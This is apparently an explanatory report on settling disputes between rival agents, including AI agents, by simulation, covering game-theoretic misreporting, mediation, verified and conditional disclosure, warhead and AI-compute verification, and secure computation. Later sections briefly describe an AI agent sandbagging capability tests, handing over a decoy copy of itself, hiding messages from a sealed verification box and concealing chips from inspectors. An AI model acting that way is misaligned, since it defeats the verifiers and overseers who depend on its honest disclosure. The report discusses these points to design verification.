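*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) includes trade, which a war would interrupt. If the gains from trade are large enough, at least one of the rules it studies supports peace without any arming. If the gains are small, both sides arm to some extent under every rule, even though they always settle. Rival agents with little to offer each other are therefore likely to keep building up strength, even if they only ever use it in simulated fights.

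## Why rivals misreport their strength, and what verified disclosure changes

Simulating a conflict requires knowing how strong each side is, and often only that side knows. If a better simulated chance of winning brings a larger share of the prize, each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength when asked.

### Reports that nobody can check

Suppose A and B are each either strong or weak, with equal probability, and each knows only its own strength. A strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.9, and two equally strong sides each win with probability 0.5. Each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A strong side puts its chance of winning at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so it expects a net gain of 0.6 of the prize from fighting. A weak side puts its chance at 0.3 and expects a net gain of 0.2.

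Suppose both sides report their strength to a simulator that divides the prize by each side's odds of winning. If B reports honestly, a weak A gets 0.3 on average by telling the truth and 0.7 by claiming to be strong. Weak sides therefore lie, so the simulator receives only claims of strength and always splits the prize equally. A strong side would get 0.5 from an equal split and 0.6 from war, so it refuses to take part.

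A cleverer procedure would not solve the problem. According to the revelation principle, a standard result in game theory, anything the parties can achieve through offers, threats and counter-offers they could also achieve through an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each side reports its private information and none gains by misreporting it. So if no incentive-compatible procedure can guarantee peace, no other procedure can either.

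No incentive-compatible procedure can always end in peace if fighting is worth 0.6 of the prize to a strong side. A given share is worth as much to a weak side as to a strong one, so if claiming to be strong brought a larger average share, weak sides would claim to be strong too. A procedure that always ended in peace would therefore have to give each side the same average share whether it was strong or weak. The two sides' shares add up to at most 1, so at least one side would average 0.5 or less, and would rather fight when it was strong. A more binding treaty wouldn't help, because the strong side wouldn't sign it.

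Peace becomes possible if war does enough damage to both sides. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by c, a strong side expects 0.7 − c from war, which falls to 0.5 when c reaches 0.2. Both sides will then accept an equal split whatever their strength. This works only because the split doesn't depend on strength, so there is nothing to simulate. With c at its original value of 0.1, the two sides could also agree to an equal split if they signed before learning their own strength, because war would then be worth an average of 0.4 to each.

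Fey and Ramsay (2008), in *Mechanism Design Goes to War*, prove a general version of this result. They take the strongest possible A's estimate of its own chance of winning and subtract the strongest possible B's estimate of A's chance. Here the difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A fixed division can guarantee peace if the two sides' combined costs of war are at least this difference; otherwise, no procedure can.

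Fey and Ramsay show that it doesn't help for a mediator to discourage false claims by confiscating part of the prize from sides that claim to be strong, because this leaves even less to satisfy the sides that really are strong. Outside money would help. In the example, a third party could add 0.2 to the prize and give each side 0.6. But in some disputes the necessary subsidy is as large as the prize.

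There is more hope when the two sides' prospects are linked, because a third party can then compare their claims. Fey and Ramsay also study a case in which A's and B's expected payoffs from war always add up to less than 1. A third party pays each side the payoff it claims to expect, provided the claims add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1 or more, at least one side has lied, and each side receives its claim minus 1, which is a loss.

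Suppose A expects 0.4 from war but claims 0.6. If B is honest, its claim is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6. The claims are compatible two times in three, and A then gets 0.6. Otherwise A loses 0.4, so it gets an average of 0.27 by lying. It would get 0.4 by being honest, the same as from war.

This requires both sides to accept the result once they have joined. Fey and Ramsay also show that no procedure can guarantee peace if either side can still go to war after seeing the terms. A simulator could use the same method to compare two accounts of a fight, but it would need the power to collect the fines.

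### How far a theorem about trade applies to war

The best-known result of this kind concerns a buyer and a seller. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, if several conditions hold:

- Each privately knows what the item is worth to them, and neither value gives any information about the other.
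- The possible values fill two overlapping ranges, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Neither party minds risk, and either can decline to take part after learning its own value.
- No outsider contributes money.

The buyer gains by understating how much the item is worth to them, and the seller by overstating it. Roughly speaking, a procedure that made both honest would have to give each of them the whole gain from the trade, which adds up to twice what the trade produces.

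Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, build on this work but point out that war always destroys something, whereas trade is only sometimes a mistake. Both sides in a conflict therefore know that some peaceful deal would be better, which makes agreement easier. In the standard trading model, parties who both know there are gains from trade can always realise them.

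Two other differences make agreement harder. The trading model assumes that the parties can't back out of a contract, whereas a state can go to war after seeing the terms. The terms may also reveal something about its opponent that makes war look more attractive. Because of these differences, Myerson and Satterthwaite's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to war, although their method does.

If both sides know the odds of winning and only their costs of war are private, a fixed division can guarantee peace. In the report's running example, A would win with probability 0.7, so giving it 0.7 of the prize leaves both sides better off than war, whatever their costs. A simulator would only need to estimate the odds, and neither side would have to report its costs.

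A might still refuse the fixed division, because in the earlier case where it was unsure of B's costs, it expected 0.80 from making a large demand and risking war. It would agree to the division only if it couldn't make that demand. Fey and Ramsay show more generally that a side can do better with low costs than with high costs only if the procedure sometimes ends in war.

When a side's strength is private, what it hides affects what both sides can expect from a fight, and peace is much harder to guarantee. Fey and Ramsay give examples of the two kinds of uncertainty. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office knew a good deal about German armaments but was unsure how far Hitler would go. In 1973 Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but did not know how well its forces would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. A simulator would have been more useful in the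 second case, if Israel had been willing to give it accurate information.

Banks (1990), in *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games*, showed that when only one side has private information, that side gets a better settlement the more it expects from war, whatever the bargaining procedure. Fey and Ramsay find that this only partly holds when both sides have private information.

### What a mediator can do without proof

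If no procedure can guarantee peace, the best one makes war as rare as possible. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, work out how an arbitrator that can enforce its decisions should do this. Each side reports its strength to the arbitrator in private, and the arbitrator either imposes a division or lets them fight.

Their model applies directly to the example above. It assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, but the example's payoffs are the same as if war destroyed a fifth of it and a strong side always beat a weak one. Two weak sides split the prize equally. When a strong side meets a weak one, they settle half the time, with the strong side getting 0.8, and fight the other half. Two strong sides always fight. Half of all disputes end in war.

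As with Meirowitz and colleagues' mediator, the wars keep weak sides honest. A weak side that told the truth would get 0.5 against a weak opponent and average 0.1 against a strong one. If it lied, it would average 0.6 against a weak opponent but get nothing against a strong one, because it would have to fight and would probably lose. Either way it averages 0.3 overall, so it has no reason to lie.

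Hörner and colleagues' main result is that a mediator who can only make recommendations prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can enforce them. In the example, a strong side can expect 0.8 from fighting a weak one, so it will accept a settlement of 0.8 without being forced.

It is less obvious how a mediator can match the best arbitrator when strong sides are more common. If each side is strong with probability two-thirds, the best arbitrator would give a strong side 0.75 against a weak one. A mediator can't just recommend 0.75, because a strong side that knew its opponent was weak would expect to get 0.8 by fighting. Instead, the mediator recommends 0.8 for the strong side five times in six and an equal split otherwise, which also averages 0.75.

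The mediator also recommends an equal split to two strong sides one time in four, and otherwise makes no recommendation. A strong side offered half the prize therefore thinks there is a three-in-four chance its opponent is strong too. It expects 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 from fighting, so it gains nothing by refusing.

With this mediator, a third of disputes end in war. If the two sides instead told each other their strength directly in honest talks, at least 40% would end in war, because a strong side would always know when its opponent was weak. In the original example, where strong and weak are equally likely, the mediator has no such advantage over open talks. Hörner and colleagues also note that Fey and Ramsay found no benefit from confidentiality when the private information was about costs.

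Hörner and colleagues also show that, in their model, there is no form of arbitration that both sides would agree to join if the third party never stops seeking a peaceful outcome. A program might be better than a diplomat at keeping a promise to walk away. But a simulator that relied on unchecked reports would sometimes have to withhold its verdict and let two strong sides fight, even though both would be better off with an equal split.

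### What changes when strength can be proved

Now suppose a side can prove its strength but can't fake the proof. In the original example, the simulator can give a strong side 0.9 against a weak one and split the prize evenly between equals. A strong side then expects 0.7, compared with 0.6 from war, and a weak side expects 0.3, compared with 0.2. Both are therefore willing to sign even after learning their own strength, and they never fight.

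| Arrangement | Strong side expects | Weak side expects | Chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War | 0.60 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Best mediator, unchecked reports | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Simulator, proven reports | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0% |

Compared with using the mediator, only strong sides gain from proof, so they should be the ones asking for inspections. Weak sides are no worse off for allowing them.

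Requiring disclosure may be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, people with good news will prove it and everyone else will treat silence as bad news, a process economists call unravelling.

Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and B can prove which it is. If B stays silent, it gets a share equal to the average chance among the types of B that would stay silent. If all of them stayed silent, the average would be 0.5, so a B with a chance of 0.7 or 0.9 would do better by proving it. The average among the remaining types would then be 0.3, so a B with a chance of 0.5 would prove it too. That would lower the average to 0.2, and a B with a chance of 0.3 would also prove it. Only a B with a chance of 0.1 gains nothing from disclosure, so silence reveals that B's chance is 0.1.

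Unravelling can fail if proof is burdensome to provide, or if the other side is unsure whether proof is possible. An AI agent might stay silent because it is weak or because it cannot reliably show what it can do. As long as the second explanation is plausible, a weak agent can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no way to prove its strength. Better verification methods would therefore make disclosure easier and silence more informative.

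### When proof exposes a weak point

Disclosure can also fail even when proof is free and everyone knows it is available. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of a country that can prove its strength only by letting in inspectors, who would also discover a weak point in its defences.

This example shows how this leads to war. Suppose B wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and A thinks B is strong with probability 0.2. Fighting loses each side 0.1 of the prize's value, and A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A weak B will accept 0.20 of the prize, while a strong B wants at least 0.60. Offering 0.20 gives A an average of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68, compared with 0.40 from offering 0.60, so A offers 0.20 and ends up at war if B is strong.

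B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A doesn't know which. A can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. If it chooses correctly, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.15. If it chooses wrongly, A loses 0.10. If A picked a place at random, it would lose 0.025 on average, so it doesn't make a sneak attack.

A strong B could let in inspectors to prove its strength. But even if a simulator then awarded B 0.70, the inspection would have shown A where to attack, and B would end up with 0.55. B expects 0.60 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out. A can therefore no longer infer from a refusal that B is weak, so it will sometimes make its low offer to a strong opponent.

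A would gladly promise not to use what the inspectors find, because it loses heavily from a war with a strong B. But once A knows the weak point, attacking is worth 0.05, so B has no reason to trust the promise. B might avoid the problem by proving its strength without revealing the weak point, but sometimes the two can't be separated, as with the exploit that Bob couldn't show to Alice.

### Disclosure to a party already bound

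DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. As with the renegotiation programs, each agent submits a program whose action can depend on the other agents' programs. Here the program also determines which of the other agents receive its agent's private information, and this can depend on their programs too.

The agents settle on an outcome and submit programs that work as follows:

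1. If every agent has submitted the agreed program, they all disclose their information to one another and carry out the outcome.
2. If one agent has submitted something else, the others share information among themselves but tell that agent nothing.
3. They then act so as to hold the agent to the lowest payoff they can.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this is stable for any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least a certain minimum, which is the best the agent could do if the others punished it while keeping their secrets from it. No agent gains by submitting a different program, because it would then get no more than its minimum. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that every stable outcome in this kind of game gives each agent at least its minimum.

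In the weak-point example, A and B could agree that A won't make a sneak attack, and that B gets 0.65 if it is strong and 0.22 if it is weak. Both types of B do better than before, when a strong B expected 0.60 and a weak one 0.20. A gets an average of 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.694, slightly more than the 0.68 it expected from its low offer. If A submits a program that leaves it free to attack the weak point, B's program discloses nothing and goes to war, which is worth only 0.52 to A.

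A weak B would rather have the 0.65 meant for a strong B, so if reports were unchecked, it would claim to be strong and the agreement would collapse. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, about agents that can make conditional commitments but can't verify one another's information, therefore covers only incentive-compatible outcomes, in which no agent gains by misreporting. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because the programs act on proven information. A weak B can't prove that it is strong, and if its program withholds the information, the others treat it as having broken the agreement.

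Conditional disclosure avoids the earlier impossibility results because it prevents a weak side from sending the same report as a strong one. Fey and Ramsay's argument and Myerson and Satterthwaite's both require that a weak side be able to do this. Without that ability, an efficient outcome, one that wastes none of the prize, can be stable even when war costs very little.

The theorem shows that such an agreement can be stable, but not that agents will reach it, because many other outcomes are stable too. In the example, A and B could divide the prize by the odds, giving B 0.70 if it is strong and 0.30 if it is weak. A would average only 0.62, less than it expected from making a low offer, but the arrangement is still stable because B's program would go to war if A made the low offer. So A and B could agree on the value of conditional disclosure and still clash over the terms. The threat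 of punishment also has to be credible, but the punishment may be a war that the punisher would rather avoid when the time comes.

### A sealed box of copies

None of this works unless each agent can see what the other's program will do before disclosing anything. The agents could exchange source code, but that code may contain the secrets they want to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that an agent could keep its private information separate from the code that governs its strategy, and show only that code.

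They also suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a sealed box. The copies can read each other's code in full but can't take any action outside the box. They work out what each agent's program would disclose and do, and report only those results to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's program has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

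In the weak-point example, A's copy could learn how strong B's army is and where the weak point is. It would also read B's program, while B's copy checked that A's program ruled out a sneak attack. If the check failed, A would learn neither fact. No outside judge is needed, because the copies do all the strategic reasoning and the box only provides security.

But the box would have to block hidden messages as well as open leaks. A copy that knows a secret might hide it in a message that looks innocent, such as the choice between two equally acceptable actions. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention cryptographic methods that let parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs, which might replace some of the physical security.

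They say that the whole scheme is an ideal, and that neither human institutions nor AI systems are transparent enough or able to commit themselves as it requires. An agent would need to show that the code it shared really controls its behaviour. In a neural network, the commitments may be buried in a vast number of learned parameters, and it is not clear that two separately trained agents could recognise each other's commitments. The agents' developers might have to plan for this together, which rivals may be reluctant to do.

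The basic theorem also uses programs that cooperate only with the exact set of programs agreed in advance. DiGiovanni and Clifton construct a more flexible program that simulates its counterparts, but it is slightly exploitable, and how to build it with machine learning remains an open question. In both versions they assume that disclosed information is true, so an agent can stay silent but can't fake a test result, hide half its forces or show inspectors a system it doesn't intend to use.

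## Checking declared capabilities against real ones

Conditional disclosure works only if what each side discloses is true. Suppose agent B tells a simulator that it has 1,000 servers running software that can break into A's systems. A needs to know that the servers exist, that B has no others, and that the software works as well as B claims. Each needs different evidence. Visiting all 1,000 servers might not reveal a second site, and neither a visit nor a search for other sites would show how well the software works.

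*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in a similar way for treaties between states. A verifier would check that developers did the computing they declared, that the resulting models have the required properties, and that no computing went undeclared at known or hidden data centres. A developer could cheat by exploiting any one gap, so a scheme is about as reliable as its weakest check.

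### Proofs about committed data

A cryptographic commitment stops a side from changing its declaration later without being detected. B takes a file that lists its forces, adds a long random number, and runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string called a hash. B sends A the hash. In practice, A can't recover the file from the hash, and B can't find a different file with the same hash. If B later hands over the file and the random number, A can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

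A zero-knowledge proof goes further and lets B prove something about its data without ever handing the data over. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain the idea with marbles. Say B has two bags of 60 marbles and wants to prove that the bags hold equal numbers without revealing the number:

1. In private, B prepares ten pairs of buckets. It puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair, and picks a new number for each pair.
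2. A chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the buckets match in all nine, they probably match in the tenth.
3. B pours one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. A counts both buckets. Equal totals mean equal bags.

If the last two buckets started with 8,412 marbles each, A counts 8,472 in both and learns almost nothing about the 60 added from each bag. If the bags held 60 and 50 instead, B could hide the difference by putting ten extra marbles in one bucket beforehand. This would work only if A happened to leave that pair until last, a one-in-ten chance. If A repeats the procedure three times, B's chance of avoiding detection every time falls to one in 1,000.

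Digital versions can use commitments in place of buckets, with the verifier choosing which ones the prover must open. These versions can confirm the result of any computation, so B could commit to a list of its servers and prove that the total is over 900 without showing A the list. The proof guarantees only that B added up the list correctly. B could have made the list up, so someone still has to count the servers.

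### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Arms control researchers have faced this gap between data and reality for decades. Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed nuclear weapons, and inspectors can check those limits by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty that covered warheads in storage would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to confirm that a container held a real warhead without learning anything about its design. An electronic device could measure the warhead and display only a green or red light, but the host might rig it and the inspectors might bug it.

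In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing each warhead with a reference warhead, using a method that never records a picture of either. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to detectors on the other side. Some parts of the object block more neutrons than others, so the raw counts would reveal what is inside. The host therefore loads the detectors with counts beforehand:

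1. The two sides agree on a reference that the inspector believes is genuine, such as a warhead the inspector picked from a deployed missile.
2. In private, the host gives each detector the counts that the reference would block. If an open beam produces 1,200 counts and the reference lets through 700, the host loads 500.
3. The inspector chooses the angle of the beam, and decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which object.
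4. The beam adds each object's own counts to the detectors.
5. If an object matches the reference, every detector ends up with about 1,200 counts, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

The random choice in the third step prevents the host from pairing a fake with detectors prepared for it. A mismatch also leaves a pattern in the counts, so a host that cheats may reveal some of its secrets.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the measurement on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a cover. They used a row of seven detectors in which neutrons form visible bubbles, and added up ten exposures for each pattern. With nothing in the beam's path, that much exposure would produce 1,191 bubbles in each detector.

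When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the counts varied no more than chance would explain. Three fakes were easy to detect: one had the pattern reversed, one had an extra steel cube and one was missing a steel cube. The fourth fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one and was harder to tell from the reference. A matching object would produce counts that uneven about 1.3% of the time, so an inspector who rejected only results with a probability below 1% would have accepted the fake. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter test or repeated measurements for differences this small. They used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and one neutron energy.

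They also calculate how often a cheat would succeed. Suppose a host presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, with one set of detectors prepared for the reference and nine for the fakes. The inspector's random choice puts the right set behind the reference one time in ten. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if 10% of mismatches go unnoticed, the cheat succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A second independent round cuts this to less than 4%.

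A panel at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found a more basic limit. If all the objects match one another, they could all be empty containers (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). The inspector therefore needs an independent reason to trust the reference object. Taking it from a deployed missile helps, but inspectors must then track it to make sure nobody swaps it. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), which simulates a related method with lower-energy neutrons, still relies on a trusted reference.

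The Sandia panel also notes that a zero-knowledge proof in cryptography convinces only the person who takes part. Anyone who only reads the record can't rule out that the two parties invented it together. An outside simulator would therefore need to make some of the random choices itself, or trust whoever made them.

### How much an inspection can safely reveal

Even if a measurement protects a warhead's design, inspectors may learn other things while on the site. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is a major reason states so seldom agree to limit their arms. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than keep the deal.

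A simplified example shows how narrow the range of acceptable detection rates can be. Suppose B would gain 0.10 of the prize by arming undetected and lose 0.15 if caught. B will comply if the chance of detection is at least 40%. The deal gives A 0.70, while war is worth 0.60 to A before any inspection. If every ten percentage points of detection also make war worth 0.02 more to A, A will keep the deal if the chance of detection is at most 50%. Inspections that catch cheating between 40% and 50% of the time therefore satisfy both sides. But if every ten points make war worth 0.03 more, A will attack once the chance of detection passes about 33%, so no level of inspection satisfies both sides on these terms. B could offer A more than 0.70, but only up to 0.85, because above that B would rather refuse inspection and fight.

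Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in several historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections, but not armies or aircraft, which would have required them. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It feared France would discover how little Britain's promise of protection against Germany was worth.

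Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. The office that had concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Better inspection methods can make a deal possible. In talks on banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't safely accept them itself. The treaty went ahead after the Americans proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

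Settling a conflict by simulation would probably require more disclosure than these treaties did. Counting battleships is enough to verify a limit on them, but a simulation would also need data on ammunition, readiness and plans, which are the kind of facts Britain wanted to hide.

### A true copy or a decoy

AI agents might disclose such facts by giving each other copies of themselves, as Clifton and colleagues suggested. But B could supply a weaker or friendlier model and keep the real one. When readers raised this problem in an online discussion, a defender of the idea replied that, as far as they knew, no work on programs that read each other's code discusses how an agent would know it had the right code.

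B could solve part of the problem by committing to its weights, which means publishing a hash of them long before any dispute. A could then check that the copy has the same hash. A match would show that B hadn't prepared the copy for the dispute, but not that B uses it. A could also ask to read the weights on the machine it is negotiating with, but B might keep a stronger version offline elsewhere.

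A needs evidence linking the file to B's conduct, much as warhead inspectors want a reference from a working missile. B's past work could provide it. If A has a reliable record of the inputs and outputs of B's system, it can run the copy on the same inputs and compare its outputs with the recorded ones.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes equipment that could produce such a record. Devices on every cable in and out of a data centre would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to a verifier, while the operator kept the data. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the work without showing it to the verifier. The design splits the light in the optical cables so that each side can check the hashes on its own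 equipment without trusting the other's processors.

If the operator misreports one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Random checks would therefore work well against an operator that routinely runs a different model from the one it declared, but poorly against one that does so rarely. If B's real strategist handles only one exchange in a million, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding any of those exchanges.

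The equipment is still only a design. Rerunning AI computations exactly is difficult because the same model can give slightly different outputs each time, and an operator might use that leeway to hide something. The method also can't detect computing at a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

### Chips and training runs

A genuine copy doesn't show how many copies B can run, so the verifier also has to check B's computing power. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to monitor AI computing on a large scale: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need the least new technology, but they depend largely on people who know about a violation and will reveal it. They would be much weaker against agents that ran their own operations with few human staff. Baker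 and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that most methods need years of research and development.

Inspectors could check how B trained a model by requiring a log of the data and the intermediate versions of the weights, then rerunning parts of the training to see whether the results match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of proof as still needing research. Even a perfect training record would establish only where the model came from, and the simulation would also need a measure of how well it fights.

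Hidden chips are harder to deal with. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that the search for them will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a high-end AI chip. But the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

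The owners of AI chips are easier to trace than the chips' locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the facilities for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. A developer could therefore have a hidden reserve of chips, and even a small one may be enough to matter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a developer that does forbidden research on secret chips and then uses the results in a large training run on monitored ones.

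### What tests can miss

The verifier has to test an agent to find out how well it performs, but a test shows only the least that the agent can do. An agent that breaks into a practice system on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts. Better tools, more computing time or further training might also raise its success rate. Baker and colleagues warn that existing tests of AI risk are limited, and that even perfect tests would miss a model that nobody knew about.

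An agent might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The verifier can't easily tell this from real weakness, even if it has the true weights, because nobody can simply read a model's abilities from its weights. Training the model on the test tasks might bring out a hidden ability, but the verifier would then have to work out whether the training had revealed the ability or created it.

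It is harder to pretend to be strong. B might memorise the answers or secretly pass the questions to a better model, but the verifier can use new problems and run the committed weights on a sealed machine. Most of the methods are likewise better at catching exaggeration than hidden strength:

| Method | Exaggerated strength | Hidden strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | Catches later changes to a declaration, but not an original lie | Same |
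| Comparison with a trusted reference | Catches fake items | Misses items that the host never presents |
| Random checks of data-centre traffic | Catch frequent false claims about which model did the work | Catch frequent undeclared work at known sites, but miss other sites |
| Search for hidden chips | Doesn't test claims of strength | Finds large sites, but can miss small ones |
| Sealed performance test | Catches most false claims of ability | Misses deliberate failure |

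This imbalance is less of a problem for a simulation settlement than for an arms treaty, because a side that hides its strength usually gets a smaller share. Suppose B's full forces would give it a 50% chance of winning, but it declares only enough for a 30% chance. If the simulator divides the prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning, B gets 0.30 instead of 0.50. If B then breaks the agreement and fights with its full forces, it loses 0.15 by fighting and can expect 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35, which is still less than the 0.50 it would get by being honest. Hiding forces in order to fight would benefit B only if surprise raised its chance of winning above 65%.

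## Running the simulation without revealing the inputs

A side may be willing to declare its forces truthfully but unwilling to let its rival read the declaration. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's weak-point example, B would let a simulator examine its defences if A learned only the verdict. A human arbiter could read both declarations and announce the verdict, but might leak them, and rival agents may not know anyone they both trust. The agents could instead run the simulation jointly under encryption, run it on hardware that hides its contents from its owner, or give their secrets to a shared AI model that can output only the verdict.

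### Calculating with numbers that neither side can see

Secure multiparty computation is a family of methods that let several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs secret. Many of these methods use secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking pieces. Suppose A's strength is 60, B's is 40, and they want the total. They agree that numbers wrap around at 10,000, so 10,060 counts as 60.

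1. A picks a random number, 7,830, and keeps it. It sends B 2,230, because the two add up to 10,060.
2. B splits 40 in the same way. It keeps 3,890 and sends A 6,150.
3. Each side adds the two numbers it holds. A gets 13,980, which counts as 3,980, and B gets 6,120.
4. Together these make 10,100, which counts as 100.

B learns nothing from the 2,230, because it is equally consistent with any strength A might have. In a longer calculation, the two sides would skip the last step and continue with 3,980 and 6,120, so neither would see the total.

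Multiplication takes more work, because neither side can do it alone with the pieces it holds. A common method uses shares of two random numbers that neither side knows, say 17 and 9, and of their product, 153. The two sides jointly reveal 60 − 17 = 43 and 40 − 9 = 31, which don't reveal the 60 or the 40 as long as the 17 and the 9 stay secret. The product of 60 and 40 is then 153 + 43 × 9 + 31 × 17 + 43 × 31 = 2,400, and each side can work out its own share of that sum. Every multiplication therefore requires an exchange of messages and a fresh set of random numbers.

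A simulator constantly has to check things like whether an attack is stronger than a defence. These comparisons are harder, because a side can't tell from its own share whether the hidden number is large or small. One solution is the garbled circuit, which Andrew Yao invented in the 1980s. A writes the comparison as a network of simple logic gates and encrypts every possible result of every gate. B gets the keys that match its own input by a method that doesn't show A which keys B took. Those keys unlock one result per gate, and each result is a key for the next gate. B reaches the final result without learning what the intermediate results mean.

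*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) gives an idea of how much communication secret inputs require. Its model needs about 435,000 comparisons for one prediction when all the inputs are secret. An older method of comparing numbers bit by bit takes 1,727 rounds of messages and 481 megabytes, while a newer one takes 90 rounds and 41.5 megabytes. If each round takes 50 milliseconds, the time spent waiting for messages falls from 86 seconds to under 5. Keeping only the drug secret, and designing the model around that, cuts the traffic to about half a megabyte. The designers of a simulator could similarly make the terrain and rules public and hide only the forces.

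Independent runs can share the same rounds, so simulating a fight 1,000 times need not take 1,000 times as long, though it does require more data. But the steps within a fight have to happen in order. A simulation with 10,000 steps and ten rounds per step would spend about 83 minutes waiting for messages, however fast the computers were. It would also have to run to its maximum length every time, even after one side had lost, because stopping early would reveal how long the fight had lasted.

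### Satellites that might collide

In 2009 a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided, leaving more than 1,800 pieces of debris over 10 centimetres across. Satellite operators could predict collisions better if they pooled their data, but many treat exact orbits as commercial or military secrets. Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, showed that secure computation could calculate the probability of a collision without the operators pooling their data.

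In *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016) built a version that needs only the two operators. Each operator enters its satellite's size, velocity and position, and how uncertain that position is. The program adds and multiplies with secret shares, and uses garbled circuits for comparisons. It builds all other operations from these, for instance by replacing an exponential function with a long sum of powers. The full calculation took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

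This is evidence that two wary parties can compute a probability from secret data. But the calculation is much simpler than simulating a war, because it treats the satellites as spheres moving in straight lines and requires only a single integral. Both operators also want the right answer, since neither gains from a crash, whereas A and B would each like the verdict to be wrong in their favour.

Suh, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) describe a method closer to a simulated fight in *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis*. It estimates the chance of a collision by drawing many random positions for the satellites and calculating the fraction that would collide. The operators and a cloud server do this on encrypted data. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. If A's true chance of winning a war were 0.6, an estimate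 from 100 simulated wars would typically be off by about 0.05, and an estimate from 10,000 by about 0.005.

Even simple steps in a simulation can be slow to compute when the inputs are secret. In *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, Varkel (2026) used European Space Agency data to test ways of estimating a satellite's position between two recorded positions. Only the method that used six recorded points was accurate enough, but using more points requires more divisions, which are especially slow in secure computation.

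### Secure computation with neural networks

To predict what AI agents would do in a fight, a simulator might have to run the agents themselves, or models of them, and those are neural networks. In *Federated Inference* (2026), even small neural networks took 18 to 75 milliseconds to run under secure computation, not counting network delay, compared with less than 1 millisecond normally.

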